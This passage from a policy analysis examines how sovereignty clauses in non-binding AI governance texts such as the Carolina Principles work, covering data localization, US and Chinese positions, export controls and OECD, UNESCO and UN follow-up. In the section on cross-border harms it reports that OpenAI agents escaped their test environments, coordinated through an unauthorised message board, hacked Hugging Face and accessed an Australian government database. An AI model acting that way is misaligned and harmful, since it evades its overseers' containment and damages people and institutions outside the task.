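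Clauses on domestic law are common because governments give up nothing by adding them. In the New Delhi declaration, the phrase "while respecting national laws" applies to a charter on spreading access to AI, which the declaration already describes as voluntary and non-binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the document. The participants also say they will respect national sovereignty as they "foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, but a shared understanding seems very unlikely to violate anyone's sovereignty.

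The phrase was already in a revised draft dated 10 February 2026, circulated to EU governments and published as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). In the remaining nine days, the negotiators corrected the grammar of the sentence containing the phrase but left the phrase itself unchanged. The draft does not indicate who proposed it.

Under UNESCO's clause on data, states may regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories", but they must comply with international law and respect the right to privacy. A 2020 expert draft called this power "data sovereignty". Member states kept the power in the adopted version but dropped the term. BRICS leaders used the term in 2025, listing it among the things that open-source development should help countries build. They were also more concerned than the G20 ministers with practical control, and warned that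 very advanced AI in the hands of a few could "create new forms of technological dependence".

Excluding military uses protects sovereignty most completely, because the text then makes no recommendation about them, whereas a qualifier only softens one. The UN General Assembly addresses military AI in a separate resolution, which excludes civilian AI (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*). The division depends on how people use a system, so one AI model could fall under both resolutions if a hospital and an army each used it.

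The Carolina Principles have no military exclusion, so their advice on faster permits, read literally, could apply to armed drones. That reading is unlikely because commerce and technology ministers do not usually control armies. UNESCO's Recommendation goes furthest in urging restraint, advising against using AI for mass surveillance and against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Many governments would regard both as security matters.

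### The clause that the UN rejected

In September 2024, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria tried and failed to add a sovereignty clause to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration with the Global Digital Compact attached. They proposed the extra paragraph when world leaders were about to adopt the pact. The paragraph, published in an amendment to the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), cited Article 2(7) of the UN Charter and repeated that the UN must not intervene in domestic matters.

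Besides that reminder, the amendment would have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its agencies were complying with this duty and to report back the following year. The paragraph also described the UN as driven by decisions between governments, which would in effect have played down the role of civil society and companies, according to the United Nations (2024).

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, complained that dissatisfied countries had been denied further negotiations, DW reported. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, then moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment, according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* (2024). The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Only Sudan joined the six sponsors in opposing it.

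The 143 governments refused to reopen a finished text, but they did not reject the principle of non-intervention. All of them had accepted that principle when they joined the UN, and many would probably have supported it in another setting.

Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. The next day Vershinin said that the documents "do not impose any obligations on the Russian Federation" where there had been no consensus, as quoted in Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). The documents would not have legally bound Russia anyway, but his statement put on record that the government did not feel politically committed either, as a sovereignty clause does for all countries.

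### Removing the sentence from the Carolina Principles

Deleting the Carolina clause would have no legal effect. The principles would remain non-binding, and every member would keep its authority to regulate technology, because that authority comes from international law and national constitutions. Similarly, Article 2(7) continued to bind the UN after the Assembly refused to repeat it in the Pact.

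A sovereignty clause in a non-binding text does not release a country from its treaty obligations. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bans most rules that require companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. If Mexico introduced such a rule for AI companies, it could not defend the rule by quoting a ministerial text about preserving sovereignty. Its partners could reply that Mexico had exercised its sovereignty by accepting the ban.

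The sovereignty clause makes more difference to how people read the principles, though several other phrases have a similar effect. Without it, ministers would still recognise "each member's respective legal frameworks" and say that governments should apply the principles "in a flexible manner", and a reluctant government could still use those phrases as excuses.

A sovereignty clause lets a government present a departure from the principles as consistent with them. Suppose South Korea required delivery drones to meet a Korean technical standard instead of an international one. A foreign manufacturer could complain that the ministers had promised to promote international standards. If the text mentioned only flexibility, South Korea would be asking for an exception and would probably have to explain why its circumstances justified it. With the clause, South Korea can reply that it has developed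 its own policy, as the ministers called on members to do. The manufacturer then has to explain why South Korea should have followed the advice on standards instead.

This reply works better for some principles than for others. No finance ministry could credibly defend long grant forms on grounds of national sovereignty. The clause matters most for the principles on regulation and standards, where one country's choices affect another country's companies. It protects strict rules as much as loose ones, since a government can cite it to resist US pressure against a powerful AI regulator or EU pressure to adopt an AI law.

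The clause could have its largest effect in later negotiations. Diplomats save time by reusing wording that governments have already accepted, and a country that wants different wording has to explain why. *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, predicted that the Compact would lead to such arguments over "UN-agreed language" on the internet and other digital policies. That prediction is sound. CEPA's other claim, that Russia and China had succeeded in shifting digital governance towards state control, is hard to reconcile with the fact that Russia disowned the Compact on the day it was adopted.

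If several countries proposed an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI models, an opponent could quote the Chapel Hill ministers, who called for national governance and mentioned only "discussions" at the international level. Supporters could answer that states have often created inspection agencies by consent, as they did for nuclear energy, and that such consent is an exercise of sovereignty. Supporters would have the better legal argument, but the opponent would have a ready quotation that most of the world's large economies accepted. Without it, the opponent would have to rely on vaguer phrases about national approaches or persuade everyone afresh.

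A comparison with BRICS suggests that this advantage is limited. BRICS leaders combined stronger sovereignty language with a call for AI governance that has "the United Nations at its core", and they wanted to put into operation a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. A sovereignty clause therefore does not commit a government to opposing international bodies, and the position it supports depends on the surrounding text.

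The Compact, the other comparison, committed governments to creating that panel and dialogue even though the non-intervention paragraph had failed. When the General Assembly set them up in August 2025, it limited both to non-military AI and told the panel not to prescribe policy in its summary reports. Governments that cared about sovereignty got much of what they wanted in the later negotiations, even though they had no such paragraph to cite.

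The G20 leaders could increase or reduce the clause's value at their Miami summit. If they repeat it in their own declaration, future negotiators can attribute it to presidents and prime ministers. If they only welcome the Carolina Principles, that welcome will cover the clause along with the rest of the document, but few people will notice it.

### Sovereignty and data localization

A data localization mandate requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India. Such rules use a state's legal authority to gain practical control, because police and regulators can reach servers inside the country, and a foreign government has a harder time cutting off access to them.

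The Chapel Hill ministers opposed some of these rules. In the supply chain pillar of the Ministerial Statement, they "seek to identify and address unnecessary market access barriers", including "unnecessary data localization mandates", slow permits and rules that force foreign companies to hand over technology. They also support "data free flow with trust", a phrase Japan promoted during its 2019 presidency to describe moving data across borders while protecting privacy. The ministers therefore call on members to preserve their sovereignty in governing technology, but treat data localization, a common use of that sovereignty, as a possible trade barrier.

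The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because a government exercises its sovereignty when it repeals a localization rule as well as when it passes one. The difficulty is who decides which mandates are "unnecessary".

Under a World Trade Organization agreement, technical rules for goods must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, and a panel can rule that a country has failed this test. The ministers borrowed the agreement's phrase "unnecessary obstacles to international trade" for their pillar on standards, but they did not adopt its system of panels. Under the Chapel Hill statement, each government judges whether its own rules are necessary, and governments rarely concede that a law they are defending is unnecessary.

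The qualifiers weaken the promise further. The ministers will address barriers "while respecting applicable legal frameworks", but a localization mandate is itself part of a country's legal framework. Read literally, this means governments should respect the same laws they are supposed to address. The drafters presumably meant privacy law and similar protections, which the sentence later mentions, but a government that wants to keep its mandate can still cite the broader wording.

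An American card company could quote the supply chain pillar against India's payments rule, arguing that the rule forces it to build extra data centres without making payments safer. India could answer that its supervisors need immediate access to the records, and quote the sentence on sovereignty. Both would be quoting the same statement correctly. The company's case would be stronger if foreign servers gave Indian supervisors equally fast access, because the rule would then be harder to call necessary, but no one has the authority under the statement to decide that question.

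The United States might then threaten tariffs to get the rule changed. India could cite the sovereignty clause in public, but the clause would give it little legal protection. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ did not regard an American trade embargo and cuts in aid as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. Tariffs might break a trade treaty, but that would be a separate claim.

The ministers left copyright to "each member's established legal processes", but they named data localization as a barrier. Governments that oppose localization mandates can quote that wording in trade talks.

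Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Russia belong to both BRICS and the G20. In July 2025 their leaders favoured building capacity in "data sovereignty", and 14 months later the G20 ministers agreed to address unnecessary localization. A government can hold both positions if it considers its own localization mandates necessary. In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly had earlier urged countries to share good practice on "trusted cross-border data flows", without mentioning localization.

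## Why rival governments accept the same sovereignty clause

On 23 September 2026, three weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting, American and Chinese officials took opposing positions on AI at the UN Security Council, although both governments had just supported the same sentence on preserving national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, according to Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) ("China stresses that AI development should not be politicised").

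The clause does not identify who threatens a country's sovereignty, so each government can read its own concern into it. American officials mostly object to international bodies, and Chinese officials to pressure from the United States. The European Union does not want its digital laws bargained away in negotiations with Washington, and several developing countries worry about depending on foreign technology. No delegation has published its reasons for accepting the clause, so the best available evidence of their motives is what officials said on other occasions.

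### What each government wants

In February 2026 Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said governance "must be local" and that countries should not join international efforts that are "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

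The same officials use "sovereignty" to sell American technology. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) offered Asian and Pacific governments export packages that would give them "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". In New Delhi he defined real AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology available, and said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg prefers "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, to the idea that a country should build every layer of its technology at home.

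Under either definition, a country can buy most of its AI from American companies and still call itself sovereign. This benefits those companies, but Kratsios has a point about self-sufficiency, since few countries could afford to make their own chips and train their own leading models. Vivek Chilukuri, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, explained American policy more bluntly, telling Rozen that increasingly capable Chinese models had made it more urgent for the administration to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem".

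China's government also defends each country's right to choose, but it directs the argument at Washington. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity. Tao and Sun (2026) summarise the paper in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, an article in the state-run Global Times. China argues that countries may choose how to develop AI and whose AI products to buy, and that nobody should force them to take sides. It also opposes technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements", and bases all these positions on the UN Charter.

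Unlike the United States, China also wants international rules. Its paper calls for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* says China is interested in the UN because it offers a chance to blunt American leadership in AI and gain influence. China has also worked outside the UN. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

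The Carolina Principles drew criticism in China despite Chinese support for them. On 11 September the state-run site China.com.cn republished a Global Times commentary by a researcher at Fudan University, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026) ("The 'Carolina Principles' hide America's selfish calculations"). He argues that the United States spreads its technology to partners while restricting its competitors, and that cheap access to foreign AI could leave developing countries dependent on it. He is right that using AI differs from being able to make it. But he repeats the mistaken claim that the principles advise against new AI regulators, and he never mentions the sovereignty clause, which a developing country could quote when turning down an American offer.

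The EU's main concern is its freedom to apply its own laws. According to The Star, the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that American companies dislike. When Trump threatened such tariffs in August 2025, a European Commission spokesperson replied that regulating economic activity on European territory was the EU's "sovereign right". The EU also wants room for cooperation, as the Commission's Henna Virkkunen showed at Chapel Hill when she asked for joint work on new risks.

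Canada had argued before Chapel Hill for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. On 21 September, it joined Germany and others in calling for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The United States did not join them. Canada and Germany had supported the sovereignty clause less than three weeks earlier and evidently did not think it ruled out such a body.

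Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called in his UN speech for the regulation of AI and large technology companies. India has put more weight on useful applications. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes an approach centred on public services and on systems that work across India's 22 languages, rather than on fully independent Indian technology. Both countries had backed "data sovereignty" as BRICS members. At Chapel Hill they also got a principle on cooperation that takes account of countries' different "stages of technological development" and supports their domestic capabilities.

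### How one sentence serves them all

The clause leaves decisions to national governments and does not specify what they should decide. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule or an outcome while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The governments at Chapel Hill did not have to agree on whether AI needs strict rules or whether the UN should write them.

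| Government | Main concern | What it can claim the clause means |
|---|---|---|
| United States | International bodies with power over AI | Countries should regulate for themselves, without a global agency |
| China | American pressure and technology restrictions | No country may dictate another's AI rules or suppliers |
| European Union | American pressure to weaken its digital laws | The AI Act is for Europeans to keep or change |
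| Canada | Public trust and safety | Canada may adopt strict safety rules and discuss international ones |
| Brazil and India | Regulation, development and dependence on foreign suppliers | Governments may regulate foreign companies and build up local ones |

All these readings fit the wording, although China's fits a little less closely because the ministers wrote "preserve" and not "respect". None of the governments had to change a law or a policy to accept the clause, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rivals have moved closer together. Kratsios had already told Fox News in December 2025 that the White House wanted allies to adopt rules "tailored to each nation's priorities", and China had made its own case for national choice by July.

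The consensus is also poor evidence that other governments share the American view of international oversight, because members can agree on national sovereignty and still disagree widely about what the UN should do. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described Trump and his allies as lonely in opposing government ground rules for AI, and noted a contrast even with President Xi. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reported that a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI governance in November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

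The different readings lead to disputes when one country's decision affects another. If China bans an American AI model and the United States bans the export of advanced chips to China, both are governing technology at national level. Each could cite the clause to defend itself and accuse the other of disregarding it.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the American company Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds. Anthropic then suspended both models everywhere, including for its American customers, according to Reuters reporting cited by Tao and Sun. The company presumably could not separate permitted users from barred ones quickly enough. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*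 (2026).

The order also cut off close allies in Europe. The Star interprets the order as a signal that Washington does not want models capable of powerful cyberattacks to reach its adversaries. That is a serious reason, and a government might reasonably act first and make exceptions for allies later, but these allies had no vote on the decision.

Legally, the United States exercised its own sovereignty and limited no other country's. Its order governed what a company under its jurisdiction could supply abroad. Italy, for example, had the same power to regulate AI within its borders on 13 June as on 11 June. A European government might have looked for a claim under trade law, but World Trade Organization agreements contain exceptions for national security.

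The allies lost practical control, because no European minister, court or regulator could restore the service. Anthropic also lost some of its freedom to choose its customers, though companies do not have sovereignty.

The order came almost three months before Chapel Hill, so it cannot have departed from the Carolina Principles. The clause would not have stopped it anyway, because deciding which models may leave the country is a form of technology governance. American officials could have quoted the clause in support of the order, and European politicians could quote it to justify spending public money on European models. European lawmakers had already responded to the order by renewing their calls for digital independence from the United States.

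The episode also damaged the American sales pitch. Kratsios had promised in New Delhi that American companies could build AI infrastructure for other countries: "They build it; it's yours." But a country may own a data centre and still depend on a model that runs on its supplier's servers. Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers, are harder to withdraw because existing copies keep working. Kratsios promotes American open-weight models, but Chinese companies offer them too, and Rozen and Whittington report that the Chinese models are becoming more popular with US businesses. The June order gave foreign buyers another reason to consider the Chinese models.

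For 19 days the United States restricted its partners along with everyone else, which does not quite fit the Fudan researcher's claim that America spreads technology to partners and restricts competitors. This may worry a government deciding how far to rely on American AI more than the policy he described would.

### Harms that cross borders

An AI system can cause damage in countries that had no say in how its developer should test it. Critics consider this the main weakness of purely national governance. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. According to a UN scientific panel cited by the Center on International Cooperation, a group of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent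 had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Australian criminal law already covers unauthorised access to government computers, and the Australian government can complain to OpenAI or restrict the company's business in the country. But Australian inspectors have no authority to enter a laboratory in San Francisco and check how it contains its agents. Australia can act within its borders after the damage is done, but the most useful precautions have to be taken earlier, in the United States.

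Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told a Security Council meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced AI. He proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Oweke adds in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the existing patchwork of national rules can create or worsen cross-border harms.

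A government can also have an incentive to reject a rule that would benefit the world as a whole. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new safety test would cost the country where AI companies are based $4 billion in delayed business but prevent $20 billion of expected damage worldwide. If only a tenth of that damage would fall on the host country, its government would be paying $4 billion to save itself $2 billion. It might well refuse, although the world as a whole would gain $16 billion. The Next Web similarly observes that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none.

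If one country did require the test, a company could threaten to move to a laxer one. Moving engineers and data centres is expensive, so it is uncertain how often companies would carry out that threat. Strict rules can also spread, because companies that sell in a large market such as the EU must meet its standards there and may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this pattern the "Brussels effect". It helps much less with an agent that escapes from a test before the company has offered it to anyone than with products on sale in Europe.

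### The case for national control

Defenders of national governance argue that countries learn by trying different rules. If Japan licenses medical AI and Britain relies on its existing medicines regulator, each can see which approach harms fewer patients. A worldwide rule would prevent that comparison. The Next Web warns that institutions created now would be built around a technology nobody understands well and would be slow to correct. The argument for national experiments is persuasive when a failure hurts mainly the country that chose the rule, as with software for screening job applicants, but it is weak for hacking agents because a failure also hurts other countries.

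A second argument is that national control keeps AI law democratically accountable, because voters can remove a government that passes a bad law but cannot easily remove the head of an international agency. Kratsios made a version of this argument when he warned against rules that serve "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". However, national control makes officials accountable only to their own voters. Australians had no vote on the American rules that applied to OpenAI's tests, and Europeans had none on the June export order. An international body would give them at least indirect representation through their governments.

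Many people also distrust any central authority over such a powerful technology. Kratsios fears that centralisation in the name of safety would make "tyrannical control" more likely. The White House complained in its 2025 AI plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, as Nextgov reported. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that, in practice, a single agency covering all of AI would have to manage UN members' rival priorities and political values.

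Nabil's argument is good against what Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls "an international traffic cop", but it doesn't count against a body with one narrow task, such as collecting reports of AI incidents. Governments that disagree about free speech can still all want to hear quickly about an escaped hacking agent.

The last reply is that governments can cooperate voluntarily without giving up any authority. Helberg said the administration was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though it had not decided what to do. The United States and China then reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the UN meetings in September. Since the two main rivals managed that, the sovereignty clause does not prevent useful agreements. On 24 November Fu Cong was still calling on all states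 to cooperate so that new technologies benefit humanity, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

Voluntary cooperation works best when every country gains by taking part, as with warnings about a new cyberattack, and worst when one country must bear a large cost for the benefit of others, as in the $4 billion example. National rules and some sharing of information are probably enough for most uses of AI, but the critics have the better argument about tests of the most powerful models.

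### Calls to slow AI development together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Earlier that month at Chapel Hill, Altman and Musk had supported the administration's call for faster adoption and light regulation, according to The Star. These positions can be compatible, since someone may want hospitals to adopt today's AI quickly and laboratories to build its successors slowly. Of the two, the Carolina Principles cover only adoption.

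In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and give government the power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

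The sovereignty clause would not prevent any of this. Most of Amodei's plan could be ordinary American legislation, which is the kind of national policy the clause calls for. The clause also would not stop the United States and China from agreeing to slow down at the same time. The main obstacle to pacing in the United States is the position of its president, who told the UN that he was "not going to stifle growth" in AI.

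Coordinated pacing also depends on trust, which the clause does not create. Each country may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but will keep going if it suspects them of cheating. At the UN in September, Amodei therefore proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess one another's most advanced AI. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what the models can do. Both ideas require governments to let outsiders learn things about their leading laboratories that they would rather keep secret.

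A government that refused could cite the clause, and its rivals would then have to decide whether to slow down without it.

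## How international bodies follow up on non-binding AI principles

Most governments already accept milder outside scrutiny than the verification systems that Amodei proposed. For example, ministries answer OECD surveys about their AI policies, and some invite UNESCO to assess how well prepared their country is. Such follow-up includes any reporting, review or meeting that checks or supports what governments do after adopting a text. None of the texts is legally binding, so the amount of follow-up depends on which body adopted the text.

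In 2019 the OECD and the G20 adopted AI principles with nearly the same wording, but only the OECD told a committee to report on what governments did next. By December 2023, 13 of the 19 countries in the G20 had signed up to the OECD Recommendation that contains the principles (OECD, 2024). The other six (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) had supported the principles only through the G20, which set up no process for checking on governments.

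### The OECD surveys governments

The OECD gave the job of following up on its AI Recommendation to its Digital Policy Committee, made up of officials from member governments, and to a working party on AI under it. The committee must report to the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, on whether governments are carrying out the Recommendation and whether the text is still relevant. Its first full report went to ministers in May 2024. Under the current text, the next is due within five years of the latest revision, so by May 2029. After that, the committee must report at least every ten years, which is a long time in a field where ChatGPT is only four years old.

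In between, the OECD runs a survey twice a year, inviting a contact point in each participating government to describe the country's AI policies, including their budgets and whom they are meant to help. The answers go into a public database, which in January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of these, 850 came from the European Union and the 46 governments that had signed up to the Recommendation. The database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD's 2026 entry on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

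The 2024 report concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation. Of the 46 that had signed up, 41 had a national AI strategy and three were writing one. Only a few countries had a strategy in 2017. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye reported that their strategies drew on the OECD principles. Most strategies covered inclusive growth, research funding and training.

These numbers measure how much policy governments produce rather than what it achieves. Governments supply the information themselves, and a strategy counts whether or not anyone carries it out. The OECD also noted that few governments had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their strategies, with Canada among the exceptions. So in most cases neither the OECD nor the government could tell whether a strategy had worked. The report treats the "wealth of policy initiatives" as proof of commitment to the principles,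 but a government might write an AI strategy only because neighbouring countries had one.

The review did lead to one definite change, a revision of the Recommendation itself. Officials found that it had fallen behind the technology, and ministers revised it on 3 May 2024. The new version covers misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Six months earlier the OECD had updated its definition of an AI system, and the EU then used the new definition in its AI Act. The G20 has no procedure for updating its copy of the principles, so it still has the 2019 wording.

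If a government ignores the survey, its page in the database will be incomplete or outdated. The Recommendation includes no penalty, ranking or complaint procedure. However, the OECD has permanent staff who will send the survey again six months later, and this follow-up is probably its main advantage over the G20.

### The G7 asks companies to report

The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, so companies, not governments, report under it. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, 20 organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire. The OECD opened it to everyone in February 2025.

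Participants explain in their own words how they manage risks and who is responsible. The OECD publishes the answers in full and names the organisation that gave them. It analysed the first round in September 2025 and found that many developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate risks. These included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

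The first round produced 25 reports. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, with separate questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications and organisations that only use them. By the end of November the OECD listed 35 more reports, for a total of 60. About two thirds of the organisations from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school. New participants included Cohere, a Canadian model developer, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

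The host country seems to affect who takes part. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did after the relaunch in Paris during France's G7 presidency. No Chinese organisation has reported in either round, although Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models.

Organisations that promise a report and fail to deliver it face no consequences. When the OECD (2026) announced the new version, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the questionnaire. By the end of November, fewer than half of them had a new report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing, although Amazon and SoftBank had reported in 2025. The missing organisations may still report, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, but the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis was 1 September. The list does not mark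 missing reports, so readers can identify them only by comparing it with the pledges.

Organisations face no consequences for submitting a bad report. The OECD says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what they submit, and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. A company that tests its systems poorly could therefore look better than one that tests them well, if its report is better written.

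OpenAI's reports illustrate the limits of this kind of follow-up. The company filed its first in April 2025. Its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and its second report appeared on the OECD's site that October. The 2025 report could have been accurate, since precautions can fail even when a company describes them correctly. But a yearly description of procedures is a poor way to find out that something has gone wrong. Later in July 2026, participants in a Brookings discussion said that outsiders could see little of how the leading laboratories manage risks internally, beyond the documents those laboratories choose to publish (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

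G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the relaunch. They invited AI executives to a working lunch and adopted nine declarations. As Tanner and colleagues note, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The process continued, and the OECD published 31 reports on a single day in October. Having the OECD run the process protected it from the leaders' loss of interest, at least for now. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and companies may put less effort into their reports if no government seems to be reading them.

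### UNESCO's binding duty to report

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, requires member states to follow certain procedures for recommendations. Under Article IV, paragraph 4, they must submit each recommendation to their "competent authorities", such as the parliament or the responsible ministry, within a year of the end of the conference session that adopted it. Article VIII requires them to report on the action they have taken. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021), the organisation prepared the AI text under its rules for this kind of recommendation.

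The conference session ended on 24 November 2021, so governments had until November 2022 to submit the Recommendation to their national authorities. A government that submitted it to parliament would have met its obligation under Article IV even if parliament rejected all of it, but would then have to report this to UNESCO.

Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, said the organization would ask its 193 member states to "report regularly on their progress and practices", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. A government that fails to report breaches a treaty duty, which is legally more serious than ignoring an OECD survey. The practical difference is small, because UNESCO cannot fine governments and other members are very unlikely to sue one over a missing report on AI ethics.

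UNESCO also offers governments a "readiness assessment", which examines a country's laws, institutions and skills. It launched the method in December 2022 and says member states had asked for help in working out how prepared they were. Chile was the first country to finish. A consulting firm hired by UNESCO carried out the assessment there with a government ministry, in four phases and under a year, according to the Chilean website Indice Latam, which reported that about 50 countries were using the method. India's report came out at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Kazakhstan began its assessment in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

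These assessments can reveal more than a list of policies. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) records that Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy, a gap that a government might not mention in a survey about its existing policies. But governments help carry out the assessments and take part voluntarily, so those with the most to hide can stay away. Each assessment also describes the situation at one moment, so UNESCO would have to repeat Cambodia's to show whether the country has since finalised a strategy.

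The United States will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. It announced its withdrawal in July 2025, objecting to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to the admission of Palestine as a member. UNESCO's constitution delays any withdrawal until the end of the following year. The United States was also not a member when member states adopted the AI Recommendation, having left in 2018 and returned in 2023.

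Withdrawal will end the duty to report to UNESCO for the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. The Recommendation's advice was never binding, but the reporting duty was, and even that lasts only as long as a government wants to remain a member. UNESCO will also lose about 8% of its budget, which could affect how many readiness assessments it can pay for.

### The UN gathers evidence and holds a dialogue

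The UN does not ask governments to report on how they follow its AI resolutions. Instead, the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI and present it at the Dialogue. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality.

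The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. It reported that AI abilities were growing faster than anyone could measure or govern them. In one study it cited, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. The panel also found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late.

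The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company promises, and finds that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no measurement tools at all. Others measure only inputs, which would mean, for example, counting the officials who attended a course but not checking whether they later made better decisions. According to the report, governance risks becoming "symbolic" without proper measurement. The panel plans a separate brief on how to evaluate these instruments. If it is specific, that brief could be more useful to the OECD and UNESCO than another set of principles. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

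An annual cycle is fast for work of this kind. According to CFR's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of the drafts. An AI report that took six years would be too outdated to be useful. Working faster means less checking, especially of the short briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

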